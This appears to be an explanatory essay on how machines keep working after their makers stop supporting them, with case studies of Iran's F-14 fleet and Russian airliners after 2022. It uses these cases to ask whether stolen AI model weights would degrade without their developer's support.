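# Technology run without its maker's help, and what it suggests about stolen AI models

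## What does a maker keep supplying after a machine or program is delivered?

Orphaned technology is a machine or program that people still use after its maker has stopped supporting them. An embargo may forbid the maker to deal with the user, as happened with Iran's American F-14 fighters after 1979. A government may have seized the equipment, the user may have a pirated copy, or the maker may have gone bankrupt or dropped the product.

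The users in these cases lose the maker's support: parts, corrections, engineering advice and shared fault reports. How much this harms them depends partly on operator capacity, meaning the user's own skill, money, staff and oversight. An airline with its own workshops and engineers can replace some of what the maker supplied, while a small clinic with an old scanner can replace little of it.

### The four kinds of support

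Brakes, pumps and seals wear out at different speeds, and the maker and its suppliers keep producing replacement parts, along with the paperwork that proves their origin. A user who loses this supply may buy through intermediaries or cannibalise one machine to keep another working.

Corrections change the design itself after delivery. In software they are called patches, and they often close security holes. In aviation the maker issues a service bulletin describing an inspection or modification, and a regulator may issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or fix a known fault in an aircraft type. Corrections often come in stages. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, first required airlines to replace suspect flight-control modules on the Airbus A350 (FAA, 2025). Airbus then developed new flight-computer software that removed the danger, and the FAA ordered airlines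 to install it. Any airline with spare modules could carry out the first measure, but the second needed people who could rewrite and re-test the software.

The maker supplies engineering judgement on faults that the manual does not cover. For example, if a mechanic finds a dent in a part of an aircraft for which the manual gives no damage limit, the airline sends measurements to the maker. The maker's engineers have the stress calculations and test results for that part, and they decide whether the aircraft may fly and how to repair it. The organisation that holds the design data and may approve such repairs is called the design authority.

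The maker also pools fault reports from its customers. This work is less visible than the corrections it issues, but the corrections depend on it. Suppose a fault appears once in a million flights. An airline that makes 50,000 flights a year will see it about once in twenty years, and will probably take it for a one-off. If the world fleet makes ten million flights a year, the maker will hear of about ten cases annually and can look for what they have in common.

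### One fault, from one airline to the world fleet

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. According to the US investigators' account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, puts the dive at four to five seconds, after which the autopilot corrected it.

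The airline made its own repair quickly. In its fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the airline traced the event to one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Mechanics followed the troubleshooting manual, replaced the computer, tested the new one, found no further faults and cleared the system for service. An airline working alone could reasonably have stopped there.

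Investigators got further by having the removed computers examined at the electronics firm Thales in France. Airbus reviewed the architecture of the whole flight-control system and found a concern with the design of the ELAC software. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked operators in an alert to act immediately. European and American regulators issued emergency directives based on the alert the same day.

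The order, as restated in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though it allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Newer aircraft needed different software, which took a few hours at most to load. Older aircraft needed new hardware, and unnamed people quoted in Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put their number at about 1,000. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work.

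The repair itself cost little. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American-registered aircraft covered might need work, at three hours and $255 of labour each, with the cost of parts unknown. Knowing what to change was the harder part. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, urged Asian and Pacific states to report any similar anomalies, which would help diagnose future problems.

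The industry achieved this success by altering thousands of aircraft on a diagnosis that nobody had yet confirmed. Even in July 2026, EASA described the computer malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Acting early was probably sensible, because the regulator feared structural failure in the worst case. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* also reports that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update, so an operator that had lost Airbus's support before that update would never have had this particular fault. Corrections can introduce new faults as well as remove old ones, and a design that is no longer updated at least avoids the new ones.

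The A320 fault was a software flaw for most of the aircraft, and makers fix flaws in ordinary office programs in a similar way. Someone outside the company finds the flaw and reports it, usually in private. The maker's programmers reproduce it, find the responsible lines in the source code (the human-readable text of the program), change them, and test the result on every version they still support. They then publish the patch, and the user's computer installs it automatically or the user's technicians install it after their own tests.

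Software differs from aviation in two important ways. Usually no regulator forbids people to run an unpatched program, so some machines stay unpatched for months or years. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the hole. A user who cannot get the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a hole in Windows that Microsoft had already patched in its supported versions.

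### Tacit knowledge

A user who obtains the maker's documents may still depend on the maker, mainly because documents do not fully record tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold and pass on by practice. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how physics laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It was cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique came from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned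 a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later explained one cause of failure. Physicists who worked only from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working model would have mounted the capacitor close to the electrode on a metal frame.

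The experts did not always know which details mattered. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and implied that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet that standard could not do it, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up, unable to explain why. Firms that bought a licence to make the laser received continuing consultancy as well as engineers' drawings, which suggests that the sellers did not expect the drawings to be enough.

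Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent so much on writing the knowledge down. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a study he did with Graham Spinardi, based partly on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code, but insisted that they still needed judgement to know which parts of a model to trust. A newcomer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed.

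Production also required judgement. Parts picked up nicks and scratches, most of them harmless, and discarding or fully testing every marked part would have cost too much. The factories therefore sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each defect mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled about 150 to 200 of these reports per weapon system every month. This is the closest parallel in either study to what an aircraft maker does for an airline that finds an unlisted dent.

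Mackenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, reports that the Soviet team took four years, slightly longer than the Americans, despite having a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The British took five years, even though some of their scientists had worked on the American bomb.

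These delays are weaker evidence than they appear. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, which took an enormous effort, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The designers he interviewed may have stressed judgement because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Each country that followed the United States also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge slowed those programs and added to their work more than it kept them from building a working bomb.

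Both studies are also limited as evidence about orphaned technology, because they concern people who had to build something, while the user of an orphaned machine already has one that works. That user needs the maker's tacit knowledge mainly when something goes wrong that nobody there has seen before. Mechanics and pilots also have their own tacit knowledge, which they keep when the maker leaves.

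### Availability, incident rate and accident rate

"Failure" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about orphaned fleets comes from mixing them up. Availability is the share of a fleet fit for use on a given day. The incident rate is the number of malfunctions or safety events without grave harm per unit of use, such as per 1,000 flights. The accident rate is the same measure for events that involve death, serious injury or major damage. The JetBlue dive counts as an incident because all 22 injuries were minor.

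A hypothetical airline shows how these measures can diverge. It owns 100 aircraft, and each one that is fit to fly makes 1,000 flights a year. The maker then withdraws its support.

| | With support | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fit to fly on an average day | 90 | 60 |
| Flights per year | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Incidents per year | 180 | 240 |
| Incidents per 1,000 flights | 2 | 4 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1 | 1 |

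Aircraft availability has fallen by a third and the incident rate has doubled. The accident rate has stayed the same because the airline keeps fewer aircraft in service, grounding any with a dangerous defect and stripping the parked ones for parts. Crews and backup systems can handle the faults that still occur in flight.

Accidents are also so rare that a real change in risk can go unnoticed. At one accident per million flights, the airline should expect 0.6 accidents in the ten years after the maker leaves. If the true rate doubled, it should expect 1.2, but would still have about a 30 percent chance of having none in that decade. A few years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen. Incidents are more common than accidents, but their counts depend on how willing crews and airlines are to report them.

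### What a thief of model weights obtains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on very large amounts of data. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) at the time, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. But RAND was asking only whether a thief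 could run and abuse the model, which is easier than keeping it working well for years.

The argument from precedent is that complex products work well partly because their makers keep supplying parts, corrections, engineering judgement and pooled fault reports, so users who lose this support should see more failures. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, without any later support, so it should fail more often for the thief than for the developer. This argument holds only if losing support, and not the operators' own weakness, raised failure rates in the historical cases. It also requires that a file of model weights depend on its developer roughly as an aircraft depends on its manufacturer.

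## How did Iran keep its F-14 fighters flying after 1979?

Iran has flown the F-14 Tomcat for 47 years without help from its maker, Grumman, or from the US Navy, the only other operator. Of the 79 aircraft Grumman delivered, probably 10 to 30 could fly at any one time after the mid-1980s, and Iran took parts from many of the others.

The F-14 Tomcat was a two-seat interceptor whose radar and Phoenix missile let its crew attack aircraft about 100 miles away. The Shah wanted it to stop Soviet reconnaissance flights over Iran, and President Nixon agreed to sell it after visiting Tehran in May 1972. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, Iran ordered 30 in January 1974 and later raised the order to 80, with spare parts and replacement engines for ten years. The first aircraft arrived in January 1976.

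Iran lost much of its F-14 workforce as well as its supplier in the 1979 revolution. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian aircrew, reports that 27 F-14 pilots left the country that year. Many technicians left with the Americans. One pilot recalled that the new government jailed some of those who stayed and murdered several.

Training had been limited even before that. The CIA memorandum *Iran* (May 1980) found that only three Iranian pilots had completed the full F-14 combat course. It also reported that mechanics were already stripping many of the 76 remaining F-14s for parts, and forecast that few, if any, would be airworthy after the end of 1980.

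The forecast was wrong. Border fighting with Iraq broke out in September 1980, and within a few days about a dozen F-14s were back in service. The government released some pilots from prison. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, a think tank, says in Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) that some of the pilots the government had purged came back to teach a new course.

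### How many could fly?

Nobody outside Iran has had a full count. The best evidence from the time is probably the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), for which analysts counted aircraft on satellite images. They looked for the activity that normally surrounds a working aircraft and assumed that sheltered fighters without it could not fly. They also saw junked fighters that Iran had probably placed near the runways to make them look operational. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), finished six months later, also estimated how many aircraft had been ready when the war began.

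Later figures are less well supported. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2011) repeats an Iranian announcement, and its *Warplanes* (2015) gives an estimate without explaining it. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) cites a survey by the trade publisher Flight Global. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) cites an estimate from an Iranian air show, and the military site Trench Art gave a figure during the Israeli strikes of June 2025.

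| Date | F-14s said to be flyable or in service | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | About 60 | Air & Space Magazine | Low: a number Iran tried to maintain |
| September 1980 | 30 | CIA, September 1984 | Moderate: assumes 40% of the fleet was ready |
| December 1983 | 14–20 | CIA, March 1984 | Fairly good: satellite count, but could miss sheltered aircraft |
| July 1984 | 10–15 | CIA, September 1984 | Moderate: counts "operational" aircraft |
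| 1984 | 40 | Air & Space Magazine | Low: conflicts with both CIA counts |
| 1985 | 25 | StrategyPage | Fairly good: a public fly-past, but on one day |
| 1986 | 25 | Air & Space Magazine | Moderate: fits the fly-past |
| 1980–88 | 20–30 | Nadimi, in Michigan Public | Moderate: a specialist's range for the whole war |
| 2002 | 25 | Iran, in StrategyPage | Low: a government claim |
| 2015 | At least 12 | StrategyPage | Low: no method given |
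| 2018 | About 24 combat-ready, 16 partly ready | The Aviationist | Low: exceeds the article's own limit of 30 airframes |
| 2019 | About 24 | Flight Global, in The National Interest | Moderate for aircraft in service, low for airworthy ones |
| June 2025 | About 12 | Trench Art | Low: a journalist's estimate |
| Early 2026 | About 10 | Tom Cooper, in Michigan Public | Moderate: a specialist's estimate |

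If Iran had 60 F-14s flying in 1980 and 25 in 1986, its flying fleet shrank by about 14 percent a year. It then shrank by only about 0.1 percent a year, to 24 aircraft in 2019. At the earlier rate, Iran would have had one flyable F-14 left by about 2008.

The steep early decline may be partly an illusion, however. Air & Space Magazine says that Iran at first "attempted" to keep some 60 aircraft operational, but also that most of the 77 surviving airframes were out of action, or at least had dead radars, just before the war. The CIA's figures fall from 30 to 15 in less than four years, but then 25 F-14s flew over Tehran in 1985. Either the CIA had missed about ten aircraft, or Iran could briefly fly some of its grounded ones without working radar or weapons. The numbers fit together best if most of the loss came in 1979 and 1980, before the war, and Iran then kept roughly 15 to 30 aircraft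 flyable.

The later plateau is also uncertain, because "in service" may not mean airworthy. An air force can list an aircraft as in service while it waits months for an overhaul or a part. The 2015 StrategyPage report mentions an F-14 that Iran had just returned to service after 14 years on the ground.

Some of Iran's airworthy F-14s may not be ready for combat. The Aviationist distinguishes fully mission-capable F-14s, which have working radar, weapons and navigation systems, from partly capable ones that Iran uses mainly for training. It cites earlier reports that about 70 percent of the airworthy aircraft were fully capable. At that rate, even if all 24 aircraft in the 2019 survey could fly, only about 17 would have been ready for combat.

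### Stripping some aircraft to fly others

A simple model shows how a fleet shrinks when its only source of parts is its own aircraft. Suppose each flying aircraft wears out six parts a year that Iran can neither buy nor make, and a stripped aircraft yields 36 usable ones. One stripped aircraft can then keep six others flying for a year, so the air force must strip one in every seven each year, a loss of 14 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, chosen to match the decline from 60 to 25.

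Now suppose that smugglers and local workshops together supply 150 parts a year.

| Years after the cut-off | Aircraft flying with no outside parts | Aircraft flying with 150 outside parts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 24 | 39 |
| 12 | 9 | 31 |
| 24 | 1 | 26 |

With outside parts, the fleet levels off at 25 aircraft, because 25 aircraft need only the 150 parts supplied each year. As a fleet shrinks, it needs fewer parts, so even a modest supply will eventually be enough for the aircraft that remain. The number of F-14s could therefore have levelled off even if Iran's access to parts never improved.

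Iran could also take parts from its grounded F-14s. The National Interest reports that 68 F-14s survived the war. If 25 were flying, the other 43 would have held about 1,550 usable parts, enough for ten years. If crews flew only a third as much and wear fell in proportion, those parts would have lasted about 31 years, or until roughly 2019.

But those 43 aircraft were far from intact. The CIA reported in September 1984 that Iran had nearly exhausted the parts on its cannibalised fighters, so stripping aircraft can hardly explain the next 35 years by itself. The model also treats all parts as interchangeable, but if the same radar component tends to fail on every aircraft, a donor is unlikely to have a working one. Parked aircraft also deteriorate, and the CIA had warned in 1980 that disuse was causing faults in the F-14's more complex systems.

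Iran could also keep its numbers up by tolerating faults. The CIA's satellite analysts were surprised to find slightly more working fighters and transports at the end of 1983 than six months earlier. They guessed that Iran had become better at cannibalising aircraft for parts, or was flying more aircraft with some systems broken. Flying with broken systems raises the count of flyable aircraft but makes those aircraft less useful and perhaps less safe.

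### Parts from abroad

Iran found F-14 parts unusually hard to buy because the US Navy was the only other operator. Many countries flew Iran's older American fighters, the F-4 and F-5, so parts for those were on sale somewhere, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006). The CIA reported in 1984 that Iran could get tyres and seats fairly easily, and some electronics at inflated prices through roundabout channels, but that F-14 parts were "almost impossible to obtain".

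Some F-14 parts still reached Iran. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating allegations that thieves had taken parts from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and sent them to Iran. National Security Journal's *F-14 Tomcat* (2025) also mentions parts from deals of the Iran-Contra era, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, but gives no quantities. The best-known shipments in that affair were anti-tank missiles and equipment for Hawk air-defence batteries. Iran-Contra is therefore weak evidence that Iran received many F-14 parts.

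Several court cases from the following decades, described in The National Interest, give a better idea of what Iran was short of. In 1998 federal agents arrested Parviz Lavi on Long Island for trying to buy parts for the F-14's TF-30 engine and ship them through the Netherlands. He received five years in prison. A parts dealer in San Diego told customs officials that a Californian company, Multicore, had asked about air intake seals that only the F-14 used. Bank records showed that Multicore had made 399 payments to military parts brokers since 1995, totaling $2.26 million. The average of about $5,700 per payment suggests that it was buying mostly small components rather than engines or complete radars. In 2003 agents arrested Serzhik Avasappian in a Florida hotel after he offered to buy F-14 parts worth $800,000.

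American controls on F-14 parts had gaps. After closing Multicore, the authorities sent its F-14 parts to the Pentagon's surplus office. In 2005 the military sold the same parts to another company, allegedly an Iranian one.

The US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006. It would normally have stored them in the Arizona desert for possible reuse, but they were now the world's largest stock of F-14 parts, which Iran needed. In January 2007 the Associated Press reported that buyers for Iran, China and other countries had exploited gaps in surplus sales. The Pentagon then suspended all sales of F-14 parts and paid a contractor at least $900,000 to destroy retired aircraft. Agents also seized four F-14s from museums and a television producer in California, saying the jets had not been properly stripped. In 2008 Congress banned all trade in F-14 parts.

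In 2014 American investigators were looking into two attempted shipments by Israeli arms dealers, so the trade continued on some scale. Published counts of Iran's fleet show no clear drop after 2007, but they are too rough to show whether the shredding grounded a few aircraft.

Iran could smuggle in replacement seals and engine parts, but it couldn't predict when they would arrive, and parts brokers could hardly advise mechanics on unfamiliar faults. Iran hired foreign technicians to provide some of that expertise. In 1984, about 120 of them, including Filipinos and Koreans, performed or supervised the difficult maintenance in its air force.

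### Local parts and substitute missiles

Iran also tried to make the parts it could not buy, in a programme it called the "self-sufficiency jihad". According to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*, engineers set out to copy simpler parts such as brakes and tyres, but the more sophisticated electronics remained out of reach. In 1984 the state-owned Iran Aircraft Industries had Swiss and Filipino help in trying to make engine parts for the older F-4, but was having little success. Iran's wider aircraft industry grew out of efforts like these.

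The radar was probably the most serious problem. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) describes a fleet in which some aircraft had fully working radars and others had weaker ones. Iran responded with an upgrade called the F-14AM, which has Iranian radar equipment and a receiver that warns the crew when an enemy radar is tracking them. Outsiders have little way to judge the upgrade, and The Space Review notes that Iran has not released photographs of a modified cockpit.

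Missiles were a separate problem, because Iran used them up. It had received 284 Phoenix missiles by late 1978. Technicians from the American manufacturer, Hughes, sabotaged 16 of them before leaving, but an Iranian officer told Air & Space Magazine that Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy. Decay did more damage than the sabotage. The CIA found in 1984 that poor storage and maintenance, missing parts and a shortage of coolant had left few of the missiles usable, and that Iranian technicians could not repair faults in the guidance systems. In 1986 Iran ran out of the missile's thermal batteries and stopped using it. Taking batteries from other missiles could not solve the problem for long, because firing a missile used up its battery.

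Iran tried several replacements for the Phoenix, which had a range of about 100 miles. Engineers adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, for the F-14. They also fitted the R-73, a heat-seeking missile of Soviet design, which could serve in a close dogfight but lacked the range to replace the Phoenix. They later developed the Fakour-90 from the Phoenix design to fill that long-range role, but TWZ judges that Iran's alternative weapons for the F-14 have had "very mixed results".

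The air force also adapted its tactics. During the war it mostly kept its F-14s over Iranian territory to guard oil terminals and cities. One or two were often enough to make an Iraqi formation turn back. Gunn (2026) reports in *How Iran got the F-14 Tomcat and kept it flying for decades* that from the 2010s the fleet moved increasingly into training, limited service and static roles.

### Were missing technicians worse than missing parts?

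Air & Space Magazine blames the shrinking fleet on heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics, and rejects the common view that spare parts were the problem. This explanation is plausible for the first two years. Iran had bought ten years' worth of spares, and Nadimi says it had large stockpiles, yet most F-14s were out of action by the summer of 1980. About a dozen then returned to service within days, while the embargo was still in force. New parts are unlikely to have arrived that quickly, so Iran probably got these aircraft flying again with the people and parts it already had.

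The explanation works less well for later years. Nadimi says that Iran used up its stockpiles very quickly once the war began. By 1984 the CIA considered American restrictions on parts a key reason aircraft were grounded, and better mechanics could not have produced thermal batteries in 1986. The magazine's witnesses may also have been biased, since they were mostly pilots and the CIA described an intense rivalry between pilots and technicians that predated the revolution.

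Iran's other American fighters offer a rough test. All three types suffered the same embargo, war and purges, but Iranian mechanics had worked on the F-4 and F-5 for more than ten years, and parts for those two were easier to find. The CIA's estimates from September 1984 give these shares of the surviving aircraft as operational:

| Fighter | September 1980 | July 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 50% | 44% |
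| F-5 | 60% | 25% |
| F-14 | 40% | 21% |

The F-14 had the lowest share in both years, as expected if either parts or experience mattered. But neither explains why the F-5's share fell furthest, even though Iran had owned the F-5 longest and could buy parts for it more easily. Combat damage may have caused the drop, because Iran lost about half its F-5s in the war. The estimates are also rough. The CIA gave a margin of about ten aircraft for the F-4 and F-5, so the true share for the F-5 in 1984 could be anywhere from 12 to 38 percent.

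The shortages of parts and skilled mechanics are also hard to separate, because skilled mechanics need fewer new parts. They can repair a circuit board, while an inexperienced mechanic may replace a whole unit because of one bad component. The CIA reported that a major overhaul of an F-4 took four to six months, up from two or three before the war, and either shortage could have caused the delay.

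Iran lacked technicians partly because American contractors left when relations with the United States collapsed, and partly because the government purged its own people. It purged more than a third of the 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war, and often filled vacancies with men it considered religiously fit rather than professionally competent. If Iran had kept its staff, it would probably have had more F-14s flying in 1980 under the same embargo. By the mid-1980s, Iran had run down its stockpiles, and the lack of parts was probably at least as important as the lack of technicians.

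### Accidents

Records of F-14 accidents are poor. The Space Review counts 16 Iranian F-14s lost during the war, seven of them in accidents. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* counts eight combat losses, including one that an Iranian F-4 shot down by mistake and one whose crew defected to Iraq. The two sources roughly agree on combat losses, but losing 16 of 77 aircraft would leave 61, not the 68 that supposedly survived the war. The figure of 68 may leave out the seven accidents.

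If the figure of seven accidental losses is right, and 20 to 30 aircraft were flying throughout the eight-year war, Iran lost about one F-14 to an accident per 23 to 34 aircraft-years. That rate sounds high, but nobody can say how much of it was due to the embargo without knowing how many hours the aircraft flew. Pilots were flying wartime patrols of four to six hours, with two or three refuellings in the air.

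The CIA reported that Iranian ground crews had sabotaged fighters, causing an F-5 to crash in 1982 and forcing several F-14s to make emergency landings. It attributed much of the sabotage to the technicians' resentment of pilots. Pilots also complained of engine, radar and landing gear faults, and some were worried enough to ask to stop flying on medical grounds. A count of these incidents would mix sabotage with wear and poor maintenance, and only some of them would be related to Grumman's absence.

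### The Israeli strikes and the survivors

Israel began destroying Iran's F-14s on the ground in June 2025. It hit two at an airport in Tehran on 16 June, but these had probably already stopped flying, according to The Aviationist's *Footage Shows Israeli Air Force Destroying Iranian F-14 Tomcat Jets* (2025). On 21 June it hit three more at Isfahan, the fleet's main base. *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* (2025) reports that at least one of those appeared operational.

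A larger attack on Isfahan followed on 7 and 8 March 2026. TWZ compared satellite images from before and after the attack and found that it had destroyed two F-14s and probably a third, and that Iran had apparently moved two others. The Space Review counts at least eight destroyed, citing satellite images of the same base from the same day. TWZ's lower count is easier to check because TWZ accounts for each of the five aircraft visible before the attack. Cooper, the aviation historian, says some of the F-14s in Israeli footage were wooden decoys that had stood in the same place for years.

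Several observers thought Iran might have no F-14s left. Jennings (2026), in *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, took an American bill to make a retired F-14 airworthy again as a hint that all of Iran's had been destroyed. But on 10 June Iranian state media released footage of an F-14 landing, which National Security Journal's *Don't Tell the U.S. Navy* took as proof that the fleet had survived. The Monexus (2026) was more cautious, noting that the video had no legible tail number and that the base was not named.

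In the most recent report, from October 2026, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV said that several F-14s and F-5s had patrolled Iran's border with Iraq and the area near Kuwait (凤凰网, *伊朗战机紧急升空巡逻，紧盯美以F-35战机敌对动向*, 2026). Its correspondent was in Baghdad and described the patrols from hearsay. Iran probably still has at least a few flyable F-14s, but nobody has published a reliable count since the March strikes.

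## Have Russian airlines become less safe since they lost Boeing and Airbus support?

Russian airliners probably malfunction more often than they did before 2022, and airlines keep about twice the normal share of their aircraft on the ground. But crashes did not clearly become more common through 2025. Accident figures for the first half of 2026 are worse, but they cover several countries and all kinds of civil aircraft.

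Russia was better equipped than Iran was in 1979. It had its own aircraft industry and experienced regulators, and it flew some of the world's most common airliners instead of a rare fighter. But it also had more to lose, because foreign-made aircraft carried 95 percent of its passenger traffic, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023).

### What Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying

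Boeing suspended parts and technical support for Russian airlines on 2 March 2022, within a week of the invasion of Ukraine. Airbus and engine makers such as CFM International also cut off their Russian customers. As Flight Safety Foundation's *Regulators’ Obligations for Compliance and Safety in an Era of Sanctions* (2023) explains, Western firms may not send service bulletins, train staff or give advice, even verbally. The ban includes advice on damage beyond the limits in the repair manual.

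The United States has also banned exports to individual airlines. Officials renewed the order against Rossiya, an Aeroflot subsidiary, four times between November 2022 and November 2024, and requested another renewal in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Western regulators may no longer send Russian airlines emergency airworthiness directives either. The airlines can still read the FAA's directives, which are published, but a directive often requires a new part or new software that they cannot get from the maker.

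Navigation data was a more immediate problem. Airlines normally receive a new database of current routes and approach procedures every 28 days. In The Insider's *We were flying with paper maps*, a Boeing 737 pilot recalls that Western data kept coming for about a month after the makers left. Crews then carried a large suitcase of paper charts. Russian replacements for the chart apps appeared six months to a year later. The pilot considers them functional now, though another remembers many errors in the early versions. An Aeroflot engineer says aircraft could previously fly with an expired database for only ten days, and that the databases had officially been out of date for three years.

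Airlines also lost access to the foreign workshops that had overhauled their aircraft. The same 737 pilot says new centres in Arkhangelsk, Moscow and St Petersburg can now do everything except repair engines. The lack of engine repair proved expensive.

### How leased aircraft became Russian

Foreign leasing companies owned about 700 of the 817 foreign-made airliners in Russia's fleet in April 2022. Sanctions required the owners to take them back, but a Russian law of 14 March let airlines register them in Russia and fly them with Russian airworthiness certificates. Some airlines later paid for aircraft they had kept, including Aeroflot, which bought ten Boeing 777s.

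The country that registers an airliner is responsible for overseeing its airworthiness. Most of the leased aircraft had been on foreign registers, so when Russia re-registered them, its civil aviation authority, Rosaviatsia, took over that role. ICAO raised a formal safety concern because Russia had registered aircraft that were still on other countries' registers. The airlines lost foreign oversight at almost the same time as the makers' support, so it is hard to blame any later decline in safety on the loss of support alone.

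The foreign registers may have mattered a lot for safety. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that aircraft registered and maintained in Russia accounted for over 80 percent of the fatal crashes it analysed from 2000 to February 2022. It estimated that people were 20 times as likely to die in one of these aircraft as in a leased one. But the leased aircraft were mostly modern airliners, while the Russian register included many old Soviet types, so the comparison exaggerates how much the register mattered.

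Russia then relaxed its rules. From May 2022, airlines could use parts certified by any country's aviation authority, without the maker's documents. They also no longer needed updates to the aircraft's software and navigation databases. In June, Rosaviatsia allowed five Russian organisations to approve minor modifications and repair documents, which is part of the design authority's job. The Flight Safety Foundation thought Russian engineers were competent to do this work but would still need the makers' engineering approvals.

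### Four ways of measuring the result

Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, counts malfunctions, and its latest total is in The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (Benson, 2025) uses data from JACDEC, a German company that monitors airline safety.

The main source on accidents is the Interstate Aviation Committee, which covers Russia and several other post-Soviet states. It announced its latest totals in *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025*, and the Russian state news agency TASS added the numbers of deaths. In *Великий почин* (2026), the business daily Kommersant counted idle aircraft at the 11 largest airlines.

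| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions, January to late November | Just over 200 (2024) | Over 800 (2025) | The Moscow Times |
| Incidents with larger aircraft | 66 a year on average since 2022 | Over 60 by October 2025 | Benson |
| Accidents in the committee's region | 46 (2024) | 31 (2025) | Interstate Aviation Committee |
| Fatal accidents in the region | 19 (2024) | 14 (2025) | Interstate Aviation Committee |
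| Deaths in the region | 65 (2024) | 77 (2025) | TASS |
| Large airlines' aircraft not flying | About 10% in a normal summer | 19%, or 130 of 673 (June 2026) | Kommersant |

### Did malfunctions really quadruple?

Malfunctions probably rose, but the reported fourfold increase in 2025 is doubtful. Novaya Gazeta Europe's 2024 count left out faults that crews or mechanics found while preparing a flight, according to 112.ua (2024). UATV's *Russian airlines report record number of accidents in 2024* describes the count as even narrower, covering only incidents after take-off. The 2025 count came from the monitoring channel Aviaincident and included malfunctions that led to cancelled flights. If the newspaper compared that total with its earlier figure of 208 for 2024, part of the increase comes from the wider definition.

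JACDEC's data also makes a sudden fourfold rise seem less likely. JACDEC had recorded just over 60 incidents by October 2025, a pace that would make the year slightly worse than the average since 2022. It leaves out small aircraft and probably misses many minor faults, so its totals should be lower than the newspaper's. But if malfunctions had quadrupled in a year, its count should have risen much more. JACDEC's chief executive, Jan-Arwed Richter, attributes part of the longer-term increase to better public reporting.

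The newspaper's earlier figures are more convincing. It found over 120 incidents in the first eight months of 2023, compared with an average of 55 in the same months of 2018 to 2022, even though airlines were flying less than before the war.

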